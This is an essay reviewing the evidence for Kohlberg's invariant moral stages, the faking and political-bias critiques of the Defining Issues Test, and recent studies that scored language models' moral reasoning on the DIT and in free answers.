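If the order is fixed, a good argument from one stage up should help a child reach the next stage, and an argument from two stages up should not make the child skip one. Elliot Turiel, then a colleague of Kohlberg's, tested this in 1966. He exposed children to reasoning one stage above their own, two stages above or one stage below, and compared them with a control group. He concluded that reasoning one stage up had the most effect and that children who changed moved to the next stage. Writers on moral education eagerly adopted this idea, and some told teachers to argue one stage above their class.

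Berkowitz (1981), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, shows how little Turiel's experiment could support. The children who heard the higher reasoning hardly developed at all, while the control group declined, and Turiel subtracted one change from the other. If untreated children fall by ten points and treated children by none, the subtraction yields a gain of ten points. This is a valid way to test whether a treatment helps, as when a drug halts a decline, but it cannot show how children move up if the treated children stayed where they were. The children also heard the arguments in only one session, which is very little for a process that is supposed to take years, and Turiel later criticized the study.

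The follow-ups had similar problems. Keasey (1973) found that children exposed to reasoning one stage above their own developed more when he tested them the next day, but he found no advantage among others he tested after two weeks. Tracy and Cross (1973) also reported development, mostly among preconventional children, but they tested only reasoning one stage up. Berkowitz and two colleagues had more success with a longer programme, in which they paired undergraduates for five discussions over about two months. Students developed most when their partner was a third of a stage ahead, and less when the gap was two-thirds of a stage or more.

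Teaching may well work best when it is a third of a stage above the learner's own reasoning, but this doesn't show that everyone must pass through the stages in the same order. Similarly, a pupil can learn French fastest from books that are slightly too hard for her even if there is no single order in which everyone must learn the tenses.

The Canadian psychologist Lawrence Walker ran a more direct test in 1982, when he gave schoolchildren arguments from two stages above their own. The children who changed moved up by one stage, as did those who had heard arguments from only one stage up. This is the best experimental support for the sequence, because the children did not skip a stage even after hearing the higher reasoning, but it doesn't show why they didn't. In a 1980 experiment, Walker had found that children at Stage 2 moved to Stage 3 only if they already had certain logical abilities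 and could take other people's perspectives. Children who lack the abilities needed to skip a stage won't skip it, whether or not that stage is necessary.

### What preschoolers already know

Turiel later became one of Kohlberg's main critics. With Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and others, he developed social domain theory, according to which children think about morality and social convention differently from early on, rather than starting with a single set of rules and learning to separate the two later.

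Researchers in this tradition ask small children whether it is all right to hit another child, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said so or the school had no rule against it. They then ask the same questions about something like leaving a coat on the floor instead of on its peg. Children of three or four tend to say that leaving the coat there is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong anyway because it hurts. Psychologists have repeated versions of this study for more than forty years, and the result is among the most robust in developmental psychology.

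Preschoolers seem to make a simple distinction between what is morally right and what their society's rules allow. This fits poorly with Kohlberg's description of Stage 1, in which a child should have no grounds for calling an act wrong when the authorities permit it. On his account, people draw this distinction only at the postconventional level, which most never reach.

Rest and colleagues agree with Kohlberg that conventional and postconventional thinking form a sequence, not two separate domains. They also distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and dealings with strangers, from the micromorality of face-to-face life, and say that Kohlberg's theory is most useful for the first. Given this distinction, one could reply that a four-year-old who knows that hitting hurts has no view on when a citizen may break a law. The Heinz dilemma involves that question, along with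 a life, a theft and a marriage.

The reply is fair, but it shrinks the theory. The sequence becomes one in how people think about organized society, and the capacity to treat harm as a reason in its own right falls outside it. That capacity is close to the core of moral competence. If children have some of it by four, it does not wait for the stages. (It may still need something else from early childhood, such as having been hit.)

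### Waves instead of stairs

People also reason at different stages in different situations. Krebs and Denton (2005) drew on studies in which the same kinds of people reasoned differently depending on the setting. Drinkers at bars and parties made lower-stage judgments about drinking and driving than they made in academic settings. Students gave lower-stage answers to a business professor than to a philosophy professor. Parents and children reasoned at fairly low stages about dilemmas in their own families. Krebs and Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with a pragmatic one, closer to everyday behaviour and to how moral orders help people cooperate.

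Gibbs (2006) replied that this was "at best premature", though he granted that Krebs and Denton had raised some legitimate questions. He noted that many neo-Kohlbergians also found Kohlberg's model inadequate and had already been revising it. A Kohlbergian can also say that the sequence concerns when people become able to reason in a certain way, not how they reason on a given occasion. Since each stage is meant to keep the insights of the previous one, adults should be able to fall back on simpler reasons. The students who reasoned better when speaking to the philosopher were evidently able to do so when they wanted to.

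So these findings are little evidence against the invariant sequence. They count more against the structured whole, the idea that one stage organizes a person's thinking, and against giving a person one score. If a professor's department can change the score, then the score depends on the circumstances of the interview as well as on the interviewee.

Rest and colleagues started from the mixture and replaced stages with three schemas, general knowledge structures in long-term memory that a situation can activate. In the Personal Interests schema, which combines elements of Stages 2 and 3, people justify an act by what the actor and those close to him stand to gain or lose. The Maintaining Norms schema corresponds to Stage 4, and the Postconventional schema bases obligations on shared ideals that are open to debate. Their account of change follows the psychologist Robert Siegler, who compared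 development to overlapping waves. He argued that children usually have several ways of thinking about a problem and that development changes how often they use each.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a girl uses the three schemas 50, 40 and 10 percent of the time at fourteen, and 15, 45 and 40 percent at thirty. She has developed a good deal, but there was no day when she left one stage and entered the next. She also did not have to finish with Maintaining Norms before she could think postconventionally, since she already did so 10 percent of the time at fourteen.

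The mixture of stages within individuals, which appears even in Kohlberg's own figures, is stronger evidence for waves than the textbook graph *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*. The graph, based on the twenty-year study, looks rather like waves because Stages 1 and 2 drop away in early adolescence, Stage 3 rises and falls, and Stage 4 keeps rising. But it shows the share of boys at each stage, and boys who each went through the stages one at a time and in order, at their own pace, would produce the same overlapping curves.

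Rest and colleagues still think that the schemas develop in a set order, but this claim is much weaker than Kohlberg's. Kohlberg said that nobody reaches Stage 5 without having been at Stage 4. Overlapping waves imply only that one way of thinking usually becomes common later than another, so an unusual learner could depart from the order without refuting the claim.

Some researchers have doubted even the weaker order. Davison and colleagues (1978) found that people's ratings of items on Rest's questionnaire, the DIT, lined up by stage. But Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (2017), in *Stage structure in objective moral judgment*, followed the same procedure with 234 people, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence of this pattern. Minnameier, in *Measuring Moral Progress*, examined two people from a longitudinal study whose development did not fit Kohlberg's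 stages but did fit a different stage theory. Two cases can't show how common such people are, but they suggest that whether someone has followed "the" order depends partly on where the theorist draws the lines between stages.

### Villages and cities

Kohlberg first studied boys in Chicago, so showing that the order is universal requires evidence from other cultures. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. Snarey and Samuelson report that he found the first four stages in virtually every cultural group, and some principled reasoning in all complex societies with elaborate systems of education, such as India, Japan and Taiwan. They also hold that culture does not change the sequence. But research outside the West and among American minorities has found genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's manual doesn't cover, so the highest stages seem more varied than he thought.

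Most of the cross-cultural studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so they share the weakness of Kohlberg's early evidence. Their most interesting result, as Crain reports it, is that adults beyond Stage 3 are rare in isolated villages and tribal communities. Kohlberg explained that care and empathy work very well among people who all know one another. Someone who moves to a city sees those norms fail among strangers and begins to see the point of a formal legal system. At university, teachers may then question the assumptions the student grew up with.

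This explanation is sensible, and it helps explain why the stages appear in order. On this account, the villager stays at Stage 3 because nothing in village life raises the problem that Stage 4 solves. Most people encounter their family first, institutions later and criticism of institutions last. If moral reasoning followed experience, it would develop in the same order, even if no stage depended on the one before.

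### Where the order could come from

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, distinguish the order in which people acquire the stages from how the stages rank in adequacy. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort nine statements about a dilemma from simplistic to wise. The statements came from Kohlberg's manual and ran from Stage 1 to Stage 5, including the steps between stages. On average, the students ranked them in Kohlberg's order. They agreed more about the lower stages than the higher ones, and individual rankings varied a lot.

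Sentence complexity probably doesn't explain this, because it was not significantly correlated with stage in any of the sets. Walker, de Vries and Bichard (1984) had also found a hierarchy after controlling for difficult language. These results give some support to the idea that later stages are better, or at least that people see them as better. But a ranking made in one afternoon can't show that anyone had to hold the lower-ranked views first.

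A person has to understand Stage 4 to reach Stage 5, but doesn't have to have passed through it. The best argument for a required order is that each stage contains the one before. At Stage 5 a person asks which laws deserve obedience, and nobody can ask that without some idea of what laws are for, which is the insight of Stage 4. This is surely right about the concepts. But Kohlberg's Stage 4 is also a period in which a person thinks that maintaining social order is what makes an act right. A student could learn in the same week that laws let strangers cooperate and that some laws are unjust, without ever believing that the law settles what is right.

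Boom and colleagues offer a reason why living at a stage might matter. They draw on Piaget's notion of reflective abstraction, in which people move on by seeing the limits of their own way of thinking. Someone at Stage 3, who looks to the expectations of their own group, comes to realize that everyone else looks to their own group too, and that this can't settle disputes between groups. A person who has worked this out may understand the weakness of Stage 3 better than one who has read about it. Whether the difference would show in their later judgments is an empirical question.

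The other explanation is that children have limited memory, perspective taking and social experience. Crain reports that children seem to reach Stage 2 only after making similar progress in logical and social thought. People typically begin to think about institutions and their rules in adolescence, a change Rest and colleagues call the discovery of society. Any of these limits would put the stages in roughly the observed order, and a learner without them might not follow that order.

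Both explanations fit a study in which no boy skipped a stage, because every boy had a child's limited memory and experience. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to loosen those limits without changing the stages.

| What researchers could do | If the limits of childhood produce the order | If mature reasoning requires the order |
|---|---|---|
| Give children written notes on what each person in the dilemma knows and wants | Some reason at a higher stage straight away, and a few skip one | They reason better within their stage, or move up one at most |
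| Follow adults from isolated villages who learn about laws and about unjust laws at the same time | Some go from Stage 3 to Stage 5 | All of them treat the law as the last word for a while |
| Teach adults about an invented society, with its rules first for half of them and its citizens' rights first for the other half | Both groups end up handling new cases equally well | The group that began with rights does worse on new cases |

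The second test would be the most informative about people, but it would take years, and interviewers would have to visit often enough to catch a short Stage 4. The third is quick but less conclusive, because the adults bring whatever they learned about rules as children. Researchers can change what a language model is trained on first, but they can't change a person's childhood to see what happens.

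Until someone runs tests like these, the sequence is a good reason to doubt a person who gives Stage 5 explanations without ever having understood Stage 4, but a much weaker reason to doubt a model. The longitudinal studies show how human beings develop, and they provide the least evidence about the highest stages, where most of the models' answers fall.

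## Whether people can give answers above their own stage

People may also give moral explanations that are more advanced than their moral understanding. If they often do, a Stage 5 answer is uncertain evidence of Stage 5 understanding even when it comes from a person, and language models are less unusual than they seem. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by testing how people respond to arguments above their own stage or by asking them to answer the DIT as someone else would.

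### Understanding an argument and liking it

In 1973 James Rest, who later created the DIT, gave people arguments written for each of Kohlberg's six stages. He compared the stage of their own reasoning (production) with the arguments they could restate accurately (comprehension) and the ones they found persuasive (preference). Kunka (1985) reviews the results in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*. People generally understood arguments below their main stage and, in most cases, arguments at that stage. About half also understood arguments from at least one stage higher, but these were mainly people who already used some higher-stage reasoning. Of 16 people who never reasoned above Stage 4, only one understood the postconventional arguments.

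People tended to favour the highest stage they could understand, but many favoured the highest stages of all without showing any sign of understanding them. Rest thought they might be sensing that the later stages were more adequate. He also acknowledged that abstract and complicated wording might attract people, who then read their own ideas into it or pick whatever seems right for a test.

So people find it easier to like a mature argument than to understand it, and easier to understand it than to come up with it. That is a reason to trust an interview over a questionnaire, because someone who cannot follow an argument about universal rights can still tick it on a list but is unlikely to invent it. This reasoning does not carry over to language models, because they can fluently produce such arguments and also restate other people's, which is how Rest tested comprehension.

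### Answering as a radical

The British psychologist Nicholas Emler and the American psychologist Robert Hogan had a different explanation for why some adults never give Stage 5 answers. They largely accepted that the first three stages develop in childhood, but argued that Stages 4 and 5 are rival political outlooks, one conservative and one liberal, and that Kohlberg had put his own at the top. On this view, a conservative with a low DIT score may understand the postconventional items but reject them.

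Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) tested this on students who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing. Each student took the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as either a radical or an extreme conservative. When they answered as themselves, the left-wing students had the highest postconventional scores and the right-wing students had the highest Stage 4 scores. When students answered as a radical, all three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level, and their Stage 4 scores fell. When students answered as a conservative, all three groups' postconventional scores fell to the same lower level, and their Stage 4 scores rose.

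If the right-wing students had been unable to grasp postconventional reasoning, they should have been worse than the left-wing students at answering as a radical would. Emler and his colleagues concluded that differences in moral reasoning among adults are largely differences in political ideology, and that the DIT measures ideology.

Thornton and Thornton, also in 1983, replied that the students might have identified the radical's items without understanding them. The postconventional items are easy to spot because they are fancy and rather vague, and tend to question the existing social order. Kunka thinks this explanation is less convincing than it sounds, because questioning the social order is a large part of what makes an item postconventional. But he grants that the students may have been using a political stereotype, with which they could have predicted what a radical would choose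 without understanding why.

Kunka also notices that this defence of the DIT can be used against it. If people can pick postconventional items without understanding them when answering as a radical, then some people who pick them when answering as themselves may not understand them either. They could have absorbed liberal attitudes and vocabulary without learning the reasons behind the attitudes. Kasat and colleagues suspect something similar of language models.

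Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* describes a version with 75 politically active students and graduates, whose answers supported Emler. Several other attempts come from accounting, where researchers often use the DIT to study professional ethics. Fisher and Sweeney had 112 accounting students answer as themselves and, two weeks later, as an extreme liberal or an extreme conservative. The students' postconventional scores rose when they played the liberal and fell when they played the conservative, according to *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004). A second study, with 137 students, had similar results.

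However, the same three critics found no significant change in either direction among 98 accounting students (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001, *DIT scores and political ideology*). With so few students divided among three groups, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They blamed the discrepancy on Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point scale of political views, on which only the middle point counted as moderate. That is probably not the reason, because when Bernardi and colleagues later counted only the middle point of their own nine-point scale as moderate, their results did not change.

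### Trying to look good

Some researchers have asked people directly to seem morally mature, rather than to role-play a radical. McGeorge (1975) had three groups take the DIT twice, once under the ordinary instructions. The other time, one group followed the ordinary instructions again, one tried to "fake good" and one tried to "fake bad". Faking bad lowered people's scores, but trying to fake good did not raise them.

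Hau's *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* reports a similar result. Chinese junior high school students pretended to be someone with either high or low principles of justice, and they could not fake high principles. Hau takes this as support for Kohlberg's theory, since a person who reasons at Stage 3 should recognize the earlier stages but not the later ones.

Yussen (1976), however, asked people to answer as an "average philosopher" would, and their postconventional scores did go up. Rest again attributed this to abstract wording, which anyone might associate with philosophers. Kunka complains that Rest was inconsistent. When people preferred high-stage arguments, Rest had suggested that they recognized the arguments' merit, but when people failed to fake good, he said that they could not recognize it.

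| Study | Whom or what people tried to imitate | Postconventional score |
|---|---|---|
| McGeorge (1975) | A good score | No significant change |
| Hau | Someone with high principles of justice | Did not rise |
| Yussen (1976) | An average philosopher | Rose |
| Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) | A radical | Rose in all three groups |
| Fisher and Sweeney (1998, 1999) | An extreme liberal | Rose |
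| Bean and colleagues | A liberal | No significant change |

Except for the accounting students in the last row, people raised their scores when they had a recognizable kind of speaker to imitate. Most adults have heard radicals argue and have some idea of how philosophers talk, but an instruction to look good doesn't give them anyone to imitate. Most people who take a moral test are probably trying to look good anyway, so the instruction may add very little.

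Emler explains McGeorge's result by arguing that people disagree about what a good answer is, so a conservative who wants to look good will pick conservative answers. A 1979 study by Meehan, Woll and Abbott, which used a moral questionnaire of Hogan's, gives this some support. Subjects shifted their scores consistently when told to apply for a job with a liberal or a conservative organization. When told only to make a favourable impression, 12 raised their scores, 8 lowered them and 5 stayed where they were.

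Fisher and Sweeney's third study, in 2001, also fits this explanation. They told some of the study's 221 accounting students that the DIT is a standardized measure of moral judgment, and asked them to identify the statements meant to represent its highest level. Conservatives given this instruction scored higher than conservatives who took the test normally. Liberals given it scored somewhat lower than liberals who took the test normally, and the political gap disappeared. At least some conservatives could find the postconventional items once they knew to look for the test designers' idea of maturity rather than their own.

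Hau's teenagers had a fairly clear description of the person they were supposed to be, but they may have been unable to understand the higher items, as Hau believes, or they may not yet have heard enough people talk that way. Researchers could test this by giving such students a dozen philosophers' answers to read, without explanation, and then asking them to fake high again. If their scores rose but they were no better at restating the arguments, they would have learned only how such answers sound. Language models have been trained on enormous amounts of this kind of writing.

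Emler later gave up part of his argument. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) ran four studies. In one, people played a Labour or Conservative constituency party choosing a candidate, and they judged imaginary candidates by the kind of moral argument each used. In another, moral reasoning scores correlated highly with political attitudes when the researchers had drawn people's attention to their political identity, but not when they had drawn it to their personal identity. Even so, Emler and colleagues concluded that only the preference for Stage 4 reasoning depends on politics, and that principled reasoning may be unrelated to it.

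In their reply, *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accept that instructions can shift DIT scores but deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity. They are right that people can be able to fake a score without most scores being faked. But this defence assumes that respondents have no particular reason to fake their answers. That is reasonable for students filling in an anonymous questionnaire, but less so for a language model after post-training, in which developers reward the answers that people approve of.

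### Items that mean nothing

The original DIT contains five lofty but meaningless items meant to catch people who choose items because they sound impressive. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) includes a sample from the revised test. In its version of the Heinz dilemma, Mustaq Singh's family is starving while a rich man in the village hoards food. One of the considerations respondents can rank is "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?"

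The meaningless items earn ranking points like any others. Researchers discard the answers of anyone whose meaningless items total 8 points or more on the original test, or more than 10 on the revised test. A person who ranked items at random would pass the original check with about 4 points, since each dilemma's 10 points would be spread over 12 items and only five items in the whole test are meaningless. Researchers catch random answers separately, by comparing each person's rankings with their ratings. A respondent could also rank one meaningless item first and another second, for 7 points, and still pass. The check therefore catches people who choose by style throughout the test, but not those who do so occasionally.

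It could also help settle how Emler's students found the radical's items. If they looked for fancy wording, they should have ranked the meaningless items higher as well, but not if they relied on knowing what radicals believe.

Discarding the people who fail the check is a loss for research on mimicry, because they are the clearest cases of it. Bean and colleagues, for example, dropped 28 of their 126 accounting students for failing either this check or the consistency check.

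A respondent who ignores the meaningless items may still be a mimic, because someone can recognize that "the epitome of eating" is gibberish without knowing why rights should limit laws. Language models learn a great deal about which sentences make sense, so a model that ignored these items would show little more than that it can recognize nonsense. A model that ranked them highly would show that it judges items by their style. Researchers who want to try this should write new items, because the published ones may be in the training text.

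### Being good with words

A person needs to read well to rank a dozen abstract questions, so the DIT may mainly measure reading. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) tested gifted adolescents to see whether the DIT adds anything to measures of verbal ability and general intelligence. They attributed the adolescents' high moral reasoning scores to verbal ability. Gifted adolescents are probably the closest human match to a language model in this literature, since they can have an adult's vocabulary with much less experience of adult life.

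Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999. According to Rest and colleagues, the reply showed that DIT scores still predict what they should, such as the effects of moral education and people's views on public policy, after allowing for verbal ability, general intelligence and political attitudes.

But this reply does not explain the gifted adolescents. A DIT score can reflect moral judgment in most people and still be too high in someone who is unusually good with words.

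The evidence that the score measures more than politics is more detailed. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) studied 96 members of a liberal and a conservative church in the same Minnesota neighbourhood. They used moral judgment (measured with the DIT), political identity and religious belief to predict members' opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. Together, the measures predicted these opinions very well (a multiple correlation of 0.79), and Narvaez and colleagues argue that moral judgment and ideology each contribute separately.

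The result was similar in a sample of students, whose scores on the revised DIT correlated at 0.50 with support for civil liberties, and at 0.51 after Rest and colleagues controlled for political identity and religious fundamentalism. This is a problem for the claim that the score measures only political views. However, the control for political identity was a single five-point self-rating from liberal to conservative. Support for civil liberties is partly a political position, so some of the remaining correlation may come from political differences that the rating did not capture.

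### Giving the other side its due

The German psychologist Georg Lind wanted to measure moral competence by the pattern in people's ratings of arguments rather than by the values they profess. The guide *Moral Competence Test (MCT)* describes his method. Respondents read two dilemmas and say whether they agree with the main character's decision. For each dilemma, they then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it, with one on each side for every Kohlberg stage.

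Lind calculates a C-score from these ratings, which is roughly the share of the variation in a person's ratings that depends on the stage of the arguments rather than the side they support. The table shows a simplified version with invented ratings from three people who all think Heinz should steal the drug.

| Argument | Ann rates by side | Ben rates by quality | Cara does some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
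| For stealing, Stage 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| For stealing, Stage 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Against stealing, Stage 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Against stealing, Stage 5 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Share due to stage | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Ann likes any argument that supports her opinion, while Ben rates a good argument highly even when he rejects its conclusion. Lind says most people find this very difficult or even impossible. This makes the C-score harder to fake than the P-score, since someone who admires noble phrases only when they support his own side will score low. But a respondent who knew how the scoring worked could presumably get a high score by rating every argument on how sophisticated it sounded.

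Lind also reports that moral competence can decline in places that offer no opportunity to use it, such as prisons and medical schools. He thinks this refutes Kohlberg's claim that the stages form an invariant sequence.

It is doubtful, though, that the C-score measures competence. Biggs and Colesante (2015) gave the test to 772 Americans in two samples. Participants rated the stages roughly as the theory predicts. But once the researchers controlled for which stages people preferred, those with higher C-scores were more dogmatic and had less democratic attitudes, which one would not expect of morally competent people.

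One possible reason is that any kind of consistency raises the score. If Ben's preferences were reversed and he always favoured the Stage 2 argument, he would still score 100 percent. A dogmatic person who applies one standard to everything could also score well. In *Alchemy and Beyond*, Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) credit Lind with noticing that people with more schooling separate high-stage from low-stage items more sharply in their ratings, and they built this into their own N2 index. But when they applied Lind's C-score to DIT data, it was no improvement on the P-score.

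A language model's score on Lind's test is also hard to interpret. People find the test hard because they have to set aside opinions they care about. A model might have no settled view about Heinz, or hold one so loosely that there is nothing to set aside. It could then rate the arguments on both sides fairly without the ability a person needs to do so.

### What people cannot report

People can tick the right items for the wrong reasons in many ways, so an interview may seem like the better instrument. Kohlberg thought it was, and once described the scoring of interviews as relatively error-free. Rest and colleagues thought this confidence was misplaced, because they doubted that people can report how they reach a judgment.

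Rest and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from outside moral psychology. Experts often cannot explain how they solved a problem in their own field. In one experiment, people could pick out which of two problems had a solution without knowing what it was. A three-year-old speaks in grammatical sentences but can't state a rule of grammar. Rest and colleagues think that moral judgment may work this way too, and that Kohlberg found so little postconventional thinking because many people grasp it tacitly but cannot express it in an interview.

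They also suspected that interviewers hear their own theories repeated back to them. They cited echoes of Rawls in Kohlberg's interviews and of feminism in Gilligan's, as well as young people who told Youniss and Yates that they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. People who have to explain a judgment may repeat whatever account of moral thinking they have heard, including one that came from psychologists. If a psychologist then quotes them as evidence for that theory, the argument is circular.

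The examples don't prove quite as much as Rest and colleagues want. Grammar and hunches are fast and automatic, whereas somebody who has spent a week deciding whether to report a colleague may well remember some of her reasons. The DIT doesn't avoid the problem by dropping the explanations. Its designers assume that the considerations people rank highly guide their decisions outside the test, but a ranking can be as far from people's real reasons as a spoken explanation can.

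Still, if they are even partly right, a person's explanation can be unreliable evidence because it leaves out considerations that affected the judgment or includes ones that did not. Rest and colleagues worried more about people who understand more than they can say. With language models, the greater worry is that their explanations are more advanced than their understanding, and asking them to explain further is a poor way to find out.

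## How language models score on stage tests

Researchers began giving language models the DIT in 2023 and have since also scored hundreds of the models' free answers by stage. Models now score high on both kinds of test. How much we can learn from the scores depends on which people researchers compare the models with and what the scorers look for in an answer.

### From chance to graduate school

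Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4. They used five of the test's six original dilemmas. Most of the models would not respond to the sixth, about a doctor who considers giving a suffering patient an overdose, so they dropped it. They also wrote four new dilemmas in case the originals were in the training text. In one, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a house near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat.

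Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list, so Tanmay and colleagues wrote 48 prompts for each dilemma, combining eight orders of the 12 considerations with all six orders of the three possible decisions.

Someone who ranks the considerations at random will average about 30.6 on this test. In three of the nine dilemmas, 3 of the 12 considerations are postconventional, which gives an average score of 25. In the other six, 4 of the 12 are, which gives 33.3. The average over all nine is (3 × 25 + 6 × 33.3) / 9, or about 30.6.

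GPT-3 scored 29.8 and GPT-4 scored 55.7. GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions, and with a shorter prompt it often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. Tanmay and colleagues cite surveys in which junior high school students score about 20, senior high school students about 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. They therefore place GPT-4 at the level of graduate students, and the five models that scored between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at the level of average adults.

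By the same norms, GPT-3 scored at the level of a high school senior. But a senior who scores 30 has presumably read the items and preferred the ones about law or loyalty, while GPT-3 largely chose items by their position. Very different ways of answering can produce the same score, whether that score is 30 or 55.

The models' scores also varied by dilemma. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on one about a principal who might stop a student newspaper, but worse than most of the other models on Rajesh's. All the models did poorly on two of the original stories, about an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life and about hiring a minority applicant in a prejudiced community. Judging by its averages with and without the prisoner story (55.7 and 58.8), GPT-4 scored about 31 on that story, where chance would give 25. All seven models agreed about what to do in the hiring story, but they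 still scored low for their reasons.

Tanmay and colleagues take this unevenness as a sign of gaps in the models' understanding. It may be, but they give no human scores for the separate dilemmas, and people might also find few of the postconventional items in the prisoner story worth choosing. Nobody had tested the four new dilemmas on people. Tanmay and colleagues wrote the considerations and agreed among themselves which stage each belonged to.

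Khandelwal and colleagues later translated the test for *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024). According to MINT Lab's review, *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 scored like a graduate student in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2-Chat did no better than chance in Hindi. The Hindi scores are weak evidence that the models' morals are shallow, because a Spanish judge with a year of Hindi would also do badly. A drop in a language that the model otherwise handles well would be stronger evidence.

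### Four chatbots, ten times each

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the revised test, the DIT-2, to two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of ChatGPT in the last week of August 2025. Each chatbot took the test ten times. The table shows the average percentage of ranking weight given to each kind of consideration, and the newer index, N2.

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | Postconventional (P-score) | N2 |
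|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

In all 40 runs, the chatbots fell into the highest of the test's seven types, for respondents with a clear and settled preference for postconventional considerations. (In their text, Han and Chua have ChatGPT 5 giving more weight to personal interest than the Claude models, but their figures show the opposite.)

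The three percentages add up to exactly 100 for every chatbot. If Han and Chua scored the test in the usual way, the lofty but meaningless items got zero percent, so no chatbot ever ranked one among its top four. The chatbots were therefore not choosing phrases merely because they sounded grand, though they could still have been choosing phrases that sounded grand and made sense.

The differences between the chatbots are small. The DIT-2 has five stories with 10 ranking points each, so one point is worth 2 percent. Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 percent lower than its predecessor, which is less than three points, and ranking a single item first is worth four. Han and Chua find the difference statistically significant, but ten runs of one chatbot are repeated measurements of a single respondent. The difference will probably recur on these five stories, though the runs are little evidence of how the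 two versions would compare on five others. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments held Claude 4.1 back, but they don't have the data to test this.

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* also used the DIT-2, but reported a P-score of 44 for ChatGPT-4o, about 15 points lower than in Han and Chua's tests. The other scores ranged from 18 for ChatGPT-3.5 to 72 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score of 18 is probably not stable, since two early versions of ChatGPT had scored above 50 on eight of Tanmay and colleagues' nine dilemmas. Developers update models without renaming them, and the wording of a prompt may also affect scores.

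The human norms vary just as much. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses* gives 38.5 to 42.3 as the typical range for graduate-level participants, well below the 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues cite. A P-score of 44 is therefore either better than a graduate student's or about the same as an average adult's, depending on the norms used. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports results from a short form of the test, on which undergraduates had a median of 50 and a mean of 52.6, and ChatGPT scored 45.8. That is slightly below the typical undergraduate score there, but it would be near the top of the college range by Tanmay and colleagues' norms.

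*Moral reasoning development norms for Defining Issue Test 2 (DIT2)* (2024) found that scores generally rise with education, but not consistently, so "graduate level" is not a fixed score even within one set of norms. The safest conclusion from all these studies is that chatbots since GPT-4 have usually ranked postconventional considerations at least as highly as educated adults do.

### Seven hundred answers in the models' own words

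On the DIT, models choose among considerations that psychologists have written. Kasat and colleagues wanted to see what reasons models come up with on their own. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, a theft of food, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor who might lie to a patient, and a broken promise. The models ranged in size from Ministral 8B, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to DeepSeek R1, with about 671 billion.

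Kasat and colleagues gave each model each dilemma with three different prompts, which asked it to answer directly, reason step by step, or respond as a moral philosopher. With three answers to every prompt, the design yields 13 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 702 answers, and they report having more than 600. Three other models (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3) assigned a Kohlberg stage to each answer and explained why.

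The judges put 55 percent of the answers at Stage 5 and 31 percent at Stage 6, which add up to the headline figure of 86 percent. Another 10 percent were at Stage 4. Model averages ranged from 5.00 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for its Qwen3-235B Thinking. Larger models tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.52), but size group accounted for only 5 percent of the variance, and even Ministral, a small model, averaged 5.17.

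Scores varied little with the prompt or the dilemma. They averaged 5.20 for direct questions, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out." Averages by dilemma ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley.

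Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each justification with the stage of the choice it supported. The two were fairly strongly associated overall (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, above all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for what the researchers regard as low-stage choices, a mismatch the researchers call moral decoupling.

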